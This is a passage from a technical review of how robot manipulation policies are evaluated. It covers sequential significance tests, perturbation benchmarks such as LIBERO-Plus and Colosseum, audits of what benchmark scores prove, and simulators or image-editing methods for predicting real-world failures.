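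Sequential tests allow these checks by demanding stronger evidence at each one. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed one called STEP for small robot experiments. It works as follows:

1. The tester chooses the allowed chance of a false alarm, such as 5%, and the maximum number of trials per condition, such as 50.
2. Software spreads the 5% evenly over the 50 possible stopping points, so each adds 0.1%. Any part that it can't use at one point carries over to the next.
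3. For each stopping point, the software works out which pairs of success counts would be rare enough if the two true rates were equal, whatever that shared rate was. These become the stopping rules, and they are ready before the first trial.
4. After each pair of trials, the tester looks up the two success counts and either stops with a decision or continues. If the maximum arrives without a decision, the result is inconclusive.

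The method saved many trials when the difference was large:

| Physical comparison | Success rates in the full data | STEP's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up a spill: familiar or unfamiliar towel and mug | 80% and 28% | After 8 of 50 trials per condition |
| Folding a towel: longer or shorter training | 92% and 56% | After 19 of 50 trials per policy |
| Putting a carrot on a plate: fewer or more scenes with distractors | 68% and 59% | None after 100 trials per condition |

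In the spill task, 16 trials would have been enough instead of 100. Planning for a maximum of 500 trials per condition instead of 50 would have delayed the decision only from the 8th trial to the 13th, so a high maximum adds few trials when the drop is large.

The carrot comparison would have needed about 500 trials per condition, if the measured rates were the true ones. This was partly because distractors appeared in 20% of the trials in one condition and 40% in the other, so most trials tested the same thing. A 9-point gap between those mixtures would imply that distractors cut success by 45 points when present. By the formula above, detecting that difference would have taken only about 20 trials per condition if one condition always had distractors and the other never did. A mixture is useful for estimating performance at a site where distractors appear in 40% of scenes, but it is an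 inefficient way to test whether distractors affect success.

STEP works only with success or failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced a method that also accepts partial scores. To test whether a change does harm, it starts with an evidence value of 1 and updates it after each pair of trials:

new evidence = old evidence × [1 + ξ × (nominal score − changed score)]

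Scores run from 0 to 1, and ξ controls how strongly each pair counts. The method adjusts ξ using earlier results, but this example keeps it at 0.5. A nominal success paired with a failure under the change then multiplies the evidence by 1.5, the reverse halves it, and equal scores leave it unchanged. The tester stops when the evidence reaches 1/0.05 = 20, which takes eight pairs that favour a drop if none favour the reverse, or ten if one does. If the change is harmless, the evidence doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the tester checks it.

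Partial scores can save more trials because they distinguish between failures. The researchers reanalysed the comparison of single-task and fine-tuned policies on Toyota's five long physical tasks, which had used 500 trials. STEP would have needed 376 trials, and the new method with milestone scores would have needed 286. On the apple task, success rates never separated the two policies, but milestone scores did so after 29 trials each. This result shows that one policy gets further through the task, but it doesn't prove that the policy finishes more often.

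Completion times also contain information that a success rate discards. Arkhangelskiy compared whole distributions of times for robots moving objects between bins. With 25 to 30 trials per object, this distinguished the policies within each of two pairs of similar policies, while success within a time limit did not. In a robustness test, a difference in completion times might only mean that the robot slows down under the change, which may or may not matter to the customer.

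Early stopping makes the measured drop in performance too large on average, because a sequential test tends to stop when the results happen to look extreme. An evaluator who only needs to know whether the new mug causes trouble can stop after eight pairs. But to report how large the drop is, the evaluator should set a minimum number of trials and run at least that many.

### Sixty trials, spent two ways

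Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of nominal trials, and the team has time for 60 more. The team could improvise, trying twelve changes five times each and marking any change under which the robot fails. Or it could pick one change and run 30 nominal trials and 30 under that change.

With five trials per change, the chance of at least one failure under a harmless change is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If all twelve changes were harmless, the team would still see failures under about five of them. Requiring two failures gives fewer false alarms but misses more moderate drops:

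| True success rate under the change | At least one failure in five trials | At least two failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (harmless) | 41% | 8% |
| 70% | 83% | 47% |
| 30% | over 99% | 97% |

The controlled option produces fewer false alarms, but 60 trials are too few to detect a moderate drop reliably. If the change lowers success from 90% to 70%, a typical result is 27 successes against 21, which has a p-value of 5.3% and just misses significance. The test detects a drop of this size about 49% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 62 trials per condition, or 124 in all, and the team would still learn nothing about the other eleven changes.

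The improvised trials are better for finding out whether any of the twelve changes is disastrous, because five attempts almost always reveal a drop to 30% success. The controlled trials give a better measure of how much one particular change matters. A team that doesn't yet know where the robot is weak should start with improvised trials, then run new controlled trials on the changes that seem to cause trouble.

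The fresh trials are essential because the team used the first ones to choose which changes to test further. Suppose the team follows up any change with at least two failures in five trials. Harmless changes that meet this rule by bad luck will have an average success rate of 58% in those trials, which looks like a 32-point drop. Including those trials in the final score would keep part of that error. Selection can also bias scores upward. *SuperSuit* (2026) reports the best of three saved versions of each policy and acknowledges that this makes the success rates too high.

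Sixty trials can cover both stages if the team is only looking for severe weaknesses. Two trials on each of the twelve changes take 24, which leaves 18 nominal trials and 18 under the change that looks worst. In two first-stage trials, the robot will fail at least once 91% of the time under a change that cuts success to 30%, and 19% of the time under a harmless change. If the team picks the right change, the second stage will confirm a fall to 30% about 98% of the time, but a fall to 70% only about a third of the time.

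To detect 20-point drops under three suspect conditions, the team would need about 83 trials for each condition and 83 nominal trials, or 332 in total. The Bonferroni correction needs to cover only three tests, not twelve, because the new trials were not used to choose the suspect conditions. At about a minute per trial, the pace of Liao and colleagues' table-top tests, this would take around five and a half hours.

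## Varying conditions in simulation, and checking what the score proves

In the last example, testing three suspect conditions against a baseline took 332 trials, or most of a working day for a robot and its operator. A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight. It can also put every object back in exactly the same place and change a single factor, which is nearly impossible on a real table. But more trials only make the success rate more precise, and it can still be misleading if the policy succeeded in a way nobody intended.

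### How a simulation suite works

A simulated scene is a set of files that list the objects, their positions and textures, the lights and the cameras. To test one factor, the software loads the base task and changes one entry, such as the table's texture. It then renders new camera images, lets the policy act on them, and checks where the objects end up to decide whether the trial succeeded. After many trials with different textures, it restores the original table and tests the next factor. In most suites, the policy has trained only on demonstrations of the unchanged tasks.

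*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) is an early large suite of this kind, with 20 tasks and 14 factors to vary, including the colour, texture and size of objects, lighting, distractors, camera position, friction and mass. Changing one factor lowered the policies' success rates by 30–50% in relative terms, and changing all the factors together lowered success rates by at least 75%.

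Those policies are now dated, but one of the experiments addresses a problem that every such suite has, which is that a lower score may reflect harder scenes as well as unfamiliar ones. A policy called PerAct fell from 34.5% success to 6.4% when every factor changed at once. After training on scenes with all the changes, it reached about 27.5%. Unfamiliarity therefore explains most of the 28-point drop. The remaining seven points suggest that the changed scenes are also harder in themselves, or at least harder to learn from the same number of demonstrations.

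Changes can also make a task easier. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026), the suite's successor, includes a banana-scooping task that gets easier when the banana is bigger. The new suite has 28 tasks, 19 factors and a second setup with two arms. It runs many simulations in parallel on graphics processors, so 200 trials for every pair of task and factor take less than half a day.

Morgan and colleagues compared π0.5 with ACT, a much smaller policy trained only on the suite's own demonstrations. Visual changes lowered ACT's success rate by about 29 percentage points on average and π0.5's by only 8 to 10. However, π0.5's success rate had less room to fall, because its nominal success averaged 21% with one arm and 13% with two, compared with 29% and 45% for ACT. The researchers excluded tasks with less than 10% nominal success from the average drops, which reduces this problem but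 doesn't remove it.

### LIBERO-Plus: seven factors and ten policies

LIBERO is a set of 40 simulated table-top tasks in four groups, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Many VLAs succeed in about 95% of its trials or more. To find out how much of this success depends on the exact test conditions, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, varied seven factors:

| Factor | What changes |
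|---|---|
| Camera | The outside camera moves up to twice as far away, moves around the scene by as much as 75°, or turns by 2° to 10° |
| Starting pose | The arm's joints start at different angles |
| Layout | Extra objects appear, or the target object moves |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights or shadows |
| Background | Textures of the walls, floor or table |
| Image noise | Blur or fog in the camera images |
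| Instruction | A language model rewrites the sentence |

They generated 500 variants for every combination of factor and task group, 14,000 in all, and tested ten policies. These are the results for five of them:

| Success, % | Nominal | Camera | Starting pose | Light | Image noise | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 61.0 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 25.3 | 71.8 |
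| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 75.8 | 63.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 76.7 | 81.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 51.4 | 73.2 |

π0 and UniVLA are one point apart under nominal conditions but have different weaknesses. A new starting pose makes π0 fail almost every time, while UniVLA still succeeds in half of its trials. Blur and fog cost π0 about 15 points and UniVLA about 70. π0-fast has the lowest nominal score of the five and copes best with a moved camera.

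Fei and colleagues describe the perturbations as modest, which is debatable for the camera. Some moves swing it 75° around the table, much farther than a bump would. The 15.8% for π0 is an average over small and large moves, so it doesn't show whether the policy would still work after a bump. A tester whose operating range limits camera movement to 2 cm would have to run the smallest moves separately.

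For the public benchmark, the researchers removed variants that all or most of the policies had solved and balanced the rest, leaving 10,030. This lowers some scores slightly, and π0's camera score on the final set is 13.8%. They also sorted the variants into five difficulty levels by counting how many of four chosen policies had solved each one. Level 5 contains the variants that all four failed, so those policies score zero on it by definition. The levels therefore measure how those four policies performed, not how large each change is.

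Each factor has between 1,076 and 1,601 variants in the final set. If a policy runs each variant once, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points at most. The true uncertainty is larger, because all the variants come from the same 40 tasks.

More recent scores are higher, but the weak points are the same. In *DIVA* (October 2026), Feng, Sun and colleagues added a module to OpenVLA-OFT that weakens the parts of the image that seem irrelevant to the instruction. They trained it only on standard LIBERO demonstrations. The overall score rose from 69.6% to 72.6%, and success with a moved camera rose from 56.4% to 62.4%. Success with a new starting pose rose only from 31.9% to 33.7%, which is unsurprising for a method that filters images.

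Training on changed scenes helps more. Fei and colleagues replayed LIBERO's recorded movements in altered scenes, kept more than 20,000 successful runs, and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. With changed starting poses, which the new training data did not include, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The camera angles in the training data differed from those in the test by 5°, so the 92.8% is mostly evidence that the policy can handle angles close to ones it has seen. The score is not comparable with that of a policy that had seen only the original camera position.

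### What the control experiments revealed

Several policies lost only about 10 points when the light changed, which could mean their vision is robust. To find out why, Fei and colleagues replaced camera images with black frames. Success fell to almost zero when every camera was black, so the policies were not simply replaying memorised movements. When only the outside camera was black, three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials, using just the camera on the robot's wrist.

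The wrist camera probably explains much of the apparent robustness to light. It films the object from close up, where a new lamp position or a shadow across the room matters less. OpenVLA-OFT lost 11 points under changed light, and the version without a wrist camera lost 27. Three other policies that use only the outside camera lost between 50 and 72. The blackout test shows that the wrist camera is often enough by itself, but it doesn't measure how much the light changed that camera's images. Saving some frames from both cameras would show that.

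The same caution applies to the camera results, because only the outside camera moves in these tests. A policy with a wrist camera keeps one undisturbed view, so its score doesn't show what would happen if someone knocked the wrist camera. An extra view also doesn't guarantee robustness, since π0 uses several cameras and its score still fell to 15.8%.

The policies also seemed robust to reworded instructions, which lowered scores by an average of 25 points, less than any other factor except the background. OpenVLA-OFT's score fell by only 16 points. The model may correctly interpret different phrasings, rely on a few keywords, or make little use of the instruction. Fei and colleagues ran two controls to distinguish between these explanations.

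In the first control, the researchers gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success on the Object tasks hardly changed, so it didn't need the instruction to do them. They report a significant drop only on the Long tasks. The lack of one on the Goal tasks is surprising, because those ten tasks share a scene, and rewording the instructions alone lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success on them to 53%, compared with at least 80% in the other groups.

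In the second control, they changed the target from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce in the same scene, and updated the instruction and success check to match. Success dropped to nearly zero. In nearly every recording they examined, the robot competently picked up the original object rather than failing to grasp the new one, which shows that its score had stayed stable under rewording because it ignored the instructions.

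This also helps explain why rewording instructions hurt performance so much more in Gao and colleagues' physical tests. Pairs of tasks in those tests shared a starting scene, so the policy needed the instruction to tell them apart. In many LIBERO scenes, the image alone is enough to identify the task.

*Colosseum V2* includes similar controls for its two policies. ACT's success barely changed with a paraphrase, another task's instruction, random English words or no instruction. On the two-armed tasks, π0.5 lost 64% of its successes with a paraphrase, 72% with no instruction, 88% with another task's instruction and 91% with random words. These results show that π0.5 was the policy using the instruction, although the paraphrase test alone would make ACT seem far better at language. π0.5's 64% loss from an equivalent sentence is still a serious weakness. Its loss under another task's instruction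 is not a weakness, because a robot that follows instructions should stop doing the original task.

A test of whether a robot follows instructions therefore needs both rewordings that leave the task the same and new targets that require the robot to do something else. A policy that ignores language will pass when the instruction is only reworded but fail when the target changes.

The layout factor also combines the effects of adding objects and moving the target. Five of the ten policies lost little performance when extra objects appeared but much more when the target moved. They seem to have learned where the target usually is. A single layout score would hide this difference, so the two effects are worth reporting separately.

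### When two factors change at once

Changing one factor at a time doesn't show whether two changes together do extra damage. Fei and colleagues measure this with a number they call the compositionality gap. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with no change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, s₁₁ the rate with both, and S the sum of all four. The gap is:

Δ = s₁₁/S − [(s₁₀ + s₁₁)/S] × [(s₀₁ + s₁₁)/S]

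If every condition gets the same number of trials, the first term is the share of all successes that happened under both changes. The second is the share we would expect if the two changes were unrelated.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 95% of unperturbed trials, 60% under each change and 20% under both. Then S is 2.35 and the gap is:

Δ = 0.20/2.35 − (0.80/2.35)² ≈ 0.085 − 0.116 = −0.031

The negative sign means that the combination is worse than expected. With 38% success under both changes, the gap would be zero. The reason is easier to see in a rearranged version of the formula:

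Δ = (s₀₀ × s₁₁ − s₁₀ × s₀₁) / S²

The gap is zero when each change multiplies the success rate by the same factor whether or not the other change is present. In the example, each change alone lowers the success rate from 95% to 60%, which is 63% of its original value. With a gap of zero, both changes together would leave 63% of 63%, or 40%, of the original value, for a success rate of 38%.

Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with six factors individually and in all 15 pairs, using 2,000 trials per condition. Every gap was negative. Twelve pairs had p-values below 5%, and five of these remain significant after Holm's correction for 15 tests. They conclude that robustness can't be broken down into separate factors.

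That conclusion depends on what we expect from two unrelated changes. Liao and colleagues found in their physical tests that the drops from two changes roughly add up, which is a harsher expectation than multiplying the rates. Both predictions can be calculated from the published results, taking 97.1% as the nominal rate:

| Changes | First alone | Second alone | Both, if rates multiply | Both, if drops add up | Both, measured |
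|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and light | 72% | 82% | 61% | 57% | 57% |
| Background and camera | 86% | 57% | 51% | 46% | 38% |
| Camera and starting pose | 57% | 39% | 23% | 0% | 19% |

For all ten pairs that don't involve the starting pose, adding the drops comes closer to the measured result than multiplying the rates. The largest error is nine points. So a tester can often estimate a combination from single changes, even though the gap is negative. Adding doesn't work when the drops are large enough to take the predicted success rate to zero. Some pairs, such as a new background seen from a new angle, are also worse than either rule predicts, so combinations likely at the site still need their own trials.

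Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-X*, go further and pile the changes on top of each other in five levels. π0.5 had the best score at every level:

| Level | What the level adds | π0.5 success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small shifts in object positions | 65.2% |
| 2 | Larger shifts | 53.2% |
| 3 | Objects trade places, and irrelevant ones appear | 36.0% |
| 4 | New colours, textures, sizes and some unfamiliar objects | 24.1% |
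| 5 | Reworded instructions | 18.0% |

Stacking changes is closer to a real move to a new room than making a single change, and it makes it easier to compare policies that all score above 90% on LIBERO. But the order affects how serious each change looks. Rewording comes last and lowers π0.5's score by only six points, which is a quarter of the successes it had left. If rewording had come first, the drop in points could have been much larger.

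*LIBERO-X* also has its own training set of 2,520 demonstrations, with an average of six tasks per scene, so the task is harder to guess from the image alone. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 29.0% of level 1 trials after training on this set, but in less than 1% after training on the much larger *LIBERO-Plus* set. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the *LIBERO-Plus* data, which shows the same few movements in many different scenes. That is plausible, but the comparison favors the *LIBERO-X* set because level 1 closely resembles its training scenes.

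### What a high benchmark score proves

The control experiments in *LIBERO-Plus* test particular policies, while *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, June 2026) tests five benchmarks that researchers often use as evidence of progress: LIBERO, CALVIN, SimplerEnv, RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0. LIBERO was the most popular, with 79 papers reporting results on it in March 2026.

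**Can a policy get the score without the skill?** The researchers built a deliberately simple policy with 90 million parameters, no language encoder and no pretraining on robot data. Instead of reading the instruction, it looks up a code that identifies the task.

| Success, % | Simple policy | OpenVLA (7 billion parameters) | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 99.0 | 84.7 | 99.8 |
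| LIBERO Object | 100.0 | 88.4 | 100.0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 98.8 | 79.2 | 99.5 |
| LIBERO Long | 92.4 | 53.7 | 98.8 |

On the other benchmarks, the simple policy scored well below the best published results. It reached about 60% on RoboTwin 2.0, where the best result was 96%, and 19% on RoboCasa, where the best was 79%. A simple language-free policy is therefore nearly enough for LIBERO, but not for every benchmark.

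The researchers saved several versions of the simple policy during training and reported the one that did best on the test, which raised its LIBERO average from 95.1% to 97.6%. They did this deliberately, because LIBERO has no separate validation set and its rules allow anyone to do the same. The lower average is still high enough to support the point.

Other policies with high LIBERO scores may still be able to follow instructions, but the score can't show whether they can, because a policy that can't read instructions scores nearly as high. Swapping the target, as Fei and colleagues did, tests the ability directly.

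A paired test can check whether a new record is larger than chance would explain, but it needs the outcome of every trial, and most papers publish only an average. Suppose an old policy succeeds in 485 of 500 trials (97%) and a new one succeeds in 490 of the same trials (98%). The p-value depends on which trials each policy failed. If the new policy fixed five of the old one's 15 failures and made no new ones, it did better in all five trials where the results differ, and the one-sided p-value is 3%. If the two policies failed in completely different trials, the new one did better in 15 of the 25 trials where the results differ, and the p-value is 21%.

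Jiang and colleagues worked out the best and worst case for each claimed improvement, and counted a claim as provably significant if it was significant even in the worst case. Only 19.8% of claims on LIBERO and 19.7% on SimplerEnv met this standard, compared with 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. Many of the other LIBERO claims could also prove significant if researchers published their individual outcomes, so failing this test does not make a claim false. The shares are higher on RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 partly because these benchmarks have fewer published results, which leaves larger gaps between scores.

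**Does the policy work only under the exact test conditions?** In CALVIN, a robot receives five instructions in a row, and the score is the average number it completes. Training takes place in three simulated scenes, where the blocks can start anywhere within a certain range. The test takes place in a fourth scene, with the blocks always in the same positions. The researchers redrew the block positions from the training range and left everything else alone:

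| Tasks completed out of 5 | Fixed positions | Redrawn positions | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 3.14 | 25% |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 23% |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 1.87 | 21% |

X-VLA completed all five tasks in 71% of sequences with the fixed positions and 46% with the redrawn ones. Jiang and colleagues note that the later policies' scores dropped more, but the three drops are nearly the same in relative terms, so this is weak evidence that the problem is getting worse.

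They found similar drops on SimplerEnv, where one task is to stack a green block on a yellow one. Starting the blocks on top of other blocks instead of on the table lowered X-VLA's success from 60% to 31%. Reversing the colours in the instruction lowered the success of a weaker policy, CogACT, from 21% to 10%. Both situations occur in the standard training data, where the reversed instruction appears in 30 demonstrations and the official one in 41.

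**Could the training data explain the score?** SimplerEnv is supposed to test whether a policy trained on videos of a real robot also works in a simulated copy of its setup, but its rules don't restrict the training data. Researchers recorded 120 scripted demonstrations per task in the simulator, within a few millimetres of the official starting positions. They then trained a tiny policy of 22 million parameters for each of the four tasks, and the four policies together succeeded in 91 of 96 trials. X-VLA, with 900 million parameters and much broader training, had scored 92. Nobody could tell from these scores that X-VLA's result could reflect real generalisation while the tiny policies' result clearly doesn't. A benchmark can prevent this by fixing the training data or by requiring developers to report how close theirs is to the test.

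### Failing outside the training range or inside it

*LIBERO-Plus* and the CALVIN experiment both show large drops after a change, but for different reasons. A LIBERO policy trained with only one camera position fails to generalise when the camera moves, because it has no examples of the new view. The CALVIN policies had trained with blocks all over the range and still did worse when the blocks left their usual test positions. Jiang and colleagues call this creeping overfitting. Over time, developers choose the designs and settings that score best on one narrow test, and performance falls behind in other conditions, even those the training data covers.

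A tester can separate the two by moving away from the official test in steps:

| Test conditions | What a drop from the row above suggests |
|---|---|
| 1. The official test, rerun on the tester's own computer | The published score depends on hardware or settings |
| 2. New starting positions from the program that made the official ones | The policy fits the particular positions on the list |
| 3. New conditions from the whole training range | The policy works well in only part of that range |
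| 4. Conditions beyond the training range | The policy doesn't generalise |

In step 2 of the audit, new starting positions from the original generator changed LIBERO scores by less than one point and CALVIN scores by at most 0.11 tasks. The CALVIN policies had become too specialised in the kind of layout that all the test sequences share, but the small change in their scores shows that they had not memorised the sequences themselves.

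Suppose the four steps give success rates of 95%, 94%, 75% and 55%. The policy lost 20 points before the conditions left the training range, so the 20 it lost afterwards are a better estimate of its failure to generalise to unfamiliar conditions than the 40-point difference between the first and last steps. A policy that fails outside its training range needs data from the new conditions or a better way to generalise. If it fails inside the range, it already has some of the relevant data, so its developers should first check how evenly the data covers the range and stop using the narrow test to choose between versions.

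The first step is necessary because simulations are less repeatable than they seem. In one LIBERO trial, Jiang and colleagues kept the policy, starting position and random seed the same and changed only the computer's processor. The simulator's state differed slightly after one step. The difference reached the camera images at step 54 and the robot's actions at step 58, and by step 88 it had affected whether the trial counted as a success. Settings can matter more than hardware. Several SimplerEnv policies earned their published scores with longer time limits than the standard 60 steps, so those scores are not a fair baseline for new perturbed trials.

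Telling steps 3 and 4 apart requires knowing what the training data contains. That is possible for CALVIN, whose demonstrations are public. For a policy with secret pretraining data, only the first two steps give a clear answer.

Finally, the new conditions may be harder. Blocks that start at random positions can end up near the edge of the arm's reach or behind another object, and then even a policy that hadn't overfit would score lower. One check, suggested by Pumacay and colleagues' experiment with PerAct, is to train a copy of the policy on the new conditions and see how much of the lost score it recovers. Where that is impractical, a scripted controller that knows the exact position of every object can attempt the same trials. If it also fails more often after the change, part of the drop comes from the harder task.

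## Predicting real failures without running the robot

A robot that fails in simulation when the camera moves won't necessarily fail in the real world. Buyers care about how the real robot performs, but physical trials are slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that one evaluation of OpenVLA took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials. Researchers have therefore tried to predict how physical trials would end by copying the real scene into a simulator, editing the robot's camera images, or having a video model generate the whole trial.

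### What a substitute has to get right

How good a substitute has to be depends on its use. To choose between policies, or to decide which lighting condition to try first, it only has to put them in the same order as physical trials would. To decide whether a robot is good enough for a café, it also has to get the success rates right, or at least the size of the drop. A substitute can get the order right and the size badly wrong, as in this invented example:

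| Policy | Real success | Predicted success | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| B | 80% | 45% | 35 points |
| C | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| D | 60% | 15% | 45 points |

The ranking is perfect, but the predictions are 37.5 points too low on average. A buyer who needs 75% success would reject all four policies, although A and B qualify.

The error here grows as success falls. A constant error would do less harm, because it would cancel out when calculating the robustness drop. If the rows were four lighting conditions for one robot, the predicted drop from the best to the worst would be 45 points, while the real drop would be 30.

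Papers usually report agreement as a Pearson correlation, r, which measures how closely the pairs of real and predicted rates follow a straight line. In the example r is 1, the highest possible value, so a high correlation doesn't show that the predicted rates are right. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out another weakness. If all the policies are about equally good, a little noise in the physical trials can change r drastically. They proposed a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

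MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|, counting only pairs in the wrong order

N is the number of policies and R is the real success rate. For each policy, the formula takes the largest gap in real success rate between it and any policy that the substitute ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps over all policies. If the substitute swapped its predictions for A and B, whose real rates are 10 points apart, the MMRV would be (0.1 + 0.1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.05. Swapping A and D would give 0.25. A lower MMRV is better, and misordering policies with nearly equal real success rates raises it only slightly.

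*RoboLab* compared four policies' simulated success rates with their ratings in RoboArena, the network of blind physical comparisons. The order matched exactly, and r was 0.68, but these results prove little about how well the simulation predicts real performance. A rating isn't a success rate, so the comparison can't show whether the simulated rates, which ran from 3.4% to 28.0%, were too high or too low. With only four policies, random guessing would also get the order right one time in 24, and even an r of 0.9 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.45 to almost 1.

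### Simulators matched to a real scene

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, the suite behind the SimplerEnv benchmark, to test policies trained only on real data. They tried to reduce only two differences between the simulator and the real world, the ones that seemed likely to mislead a policy. To match the movements, they replayed recorded actions in the simulator and tuned the stiffness and damping of the joints until the simulated arm followed the real arm's path. To match the images, they pasted a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the robot.

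Across six policies, the average r was 0.924 and the MMRV was 0.056. A common shortcut, measuring how closely a policy's outputs match held-out demonstrations, did far worse, with an r of 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375.

SIMPLER also predicted some drops in success well. New plain tabletops lowered the success of two policies by an average of 4 points in reality and 2 in simulation, while patterned tabletops lowered it by 25 in reality and 24 in simulation. In simulation, a policy called Octo-Base was also very sensitive to the look of the robot's arm, and another policy, RT-1-X, was less so. Nobody had tested this physically, so the researchers covered the real arm in gift wrap, and Octo-Base's performance again dropped more.

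More realism doesn't always make a simulator more accurate. On drawer tasks, adding realistic textures without the real background widened the average gap between simulated and real success from 27 to 33 points. With all the corrections together, the gap shrank to 14 points. Li and colleagues suspect that mismatched parts of a scene confuse the policies.

Simulated results that agree well with real ones for one set of policies may also not do so for another. *AutoEval* (2025) found a policy that did very poorly at putting an eggplant in a sink in the SIMPLER simulator but often succeeded on the real robot, so a tester who relied on the simulator would have rejected it.

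SIMPLER's pasted background has another limitation, which is that it can't follow a camera that moves with the wrist. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, rebuild the whole scene in three dimensions instead:

1. Someone films the empty scene for two to five minutes.
2. Software turns the video into a large set of small coloured discs, which reproduce the scene's appearance from any angle, and a solid surface for the physics engine.
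3. A generative model turns photographs of each object into a 3D model.
4. The user places the objects and a scanned robot in the scene and defines success.

This takes about 20 minutes of human work and less than an hour in total, so a tester could scan the café where a robot will work. In six scenes, with 20 physical trials per policy in each, r averaged 0.9 and was never below 0.81. LIBERO scores were much less useful because nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, although their real performance ranged from poor to good.

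Before the test, Jain and colleagues briefly trained every policy on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Without this step, the agreement between simulated and real results was too weak to rank the policies. An experiment that combined real movements with simulated images suggested that the images, not the physics, caused most of the error. The extra training reduces this error, but it could also make the tested copy more robust to visual changes than the original policy, which matters when testing robustness. The comparison doesn't settle whether this happens, because it covered differences between policies rather than how much a policy's performance drops under a change.

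*RoboLab* avoids both the scanning and the extra training by assembling scenes from a library of realistic objects. To estimate which factors most affect success, it also moves the cameras and objects at random, runs the policy, and works out which positions were most common among the successes. If the successes cluster around the camera's normal position, the policy depends on that position.

The wrist camera's position mattered most. On two simple tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 60% of trials when the wrist camera moved and 85% when the outside camera moved. For π0, the rates were 10% and 50%. *LIBERO-Plus* had moved only the outside camera, so its scores probably don't reflect the more serious weakness. Object position also mattered. Success was most common when the object was about half a metre from the robot's base, within easy reach of the arm.

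The robustness to lighting that *RoboLab* attributes to the models holds mainly for π0.5. With strong shadows, π0.5 succeeded every time and π0 never did. The published results don't include success rates for the unchanged versions of these two tasks, so readers can't calculate the drops in success. The check against RoboArena covered only the overall ranking of policies, and whether a real robot is equally sensitive to its wrist camera is still unknown.

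All of these simulators work best with rigid objects. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists complex contact, motor errors and sensor noise among the things simulation can't fully capture. A test of folding laundry or plugging in a cable therefore needs physical trials much sooner than a test of moving blocks.

### Predicting failure from edited photographs

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, skip the trial altogether. Red teaming means looking for a system's weaknesses on purpose. Their method, RoboART, estimates from still images how often a policy would succeed after a change:

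1. Take about 100 camera images from the start of ordinary trials that the policy did not train on.
2. Have an image-editing model add the change, for example a person standing close to the table. It makes four versions of each image, and a vision-language model picks the best one or discards them all.
3. Feed each edited image to the policy and record the list of numbers that the network uses internally to represent it. Measure how far this list is from those of the most similar training images.
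4. Choose a threshold that flags ordinary images as unusual at the same rate as the policy ordinarily fails. For a policy with 65% success, the threshold should flag 35% of them.
5. Count how many edited images exceed the threshold. The predicted success rate is 1 minus that share.

If 80 of 100 edited images exceed the threshold, the predicted success rate is 20%. The distance in the third step is usually the cosine distance, 1 − (u·v)/(|u||v|), where u and v are the two lists. It is zero when they point in the same direction. Because the distance is computed from the policy's own internal numbers, a photograph that is ordinary for one policy can be strange for another. Similar detectors can also warn of a coming failure while a robot works.

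The method assumes that unfamiliar images lead to failure about as often as the threshold implies. Nothing guarantees this, so Majumdar and colleagues tested it in more than 500 physical trials. Two policies had to grasp objects under twelve conditions: three colours of light, three table colours, four distracting objects, a person near the table, and a different table height. Each condition had at least 20 trials per policy.

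On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other. The rank correlations between predicted and real difficulty were 0.8 and 0.7. RoboART correctly predicted that changing the table height by a few centimetres would reduce success far more than a person standing nearby. The new height lowered one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while the person made almost no difference.

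Majumdar and colleagues say that an error of 0.19 is roughly the noise to expect from about 20 trials. That estimate seems too high. Even if every prediction were perfect, chance would produce an average gap of up to about 0.09 with 20 trials per condition. Noise could therefore explain most of the 0.10 error but less than half of the 0.19 error.

An average error of 0.19 is small enough for choosing which conditions to test physically, but too large for certifying a robot. If the success rate is predicted to fall from 65% to 10%, the condition deserves physical trials even if the true figure is 30%. But a predicted success rate of 90% could easily mean a real one of 71%, which is almost three times as many failures, and some predictions miss by more than the average. For certification, the useful quantity is the probability that the real success rate exceeds the required level. *Robot Policy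 Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating this probability from simulated results but does not yet measure it.

The comparison also used a different number of similar images for each of the two policies, and for one of them this number affected the accuracy. A tester without physical results has no obvious way to choose the number.

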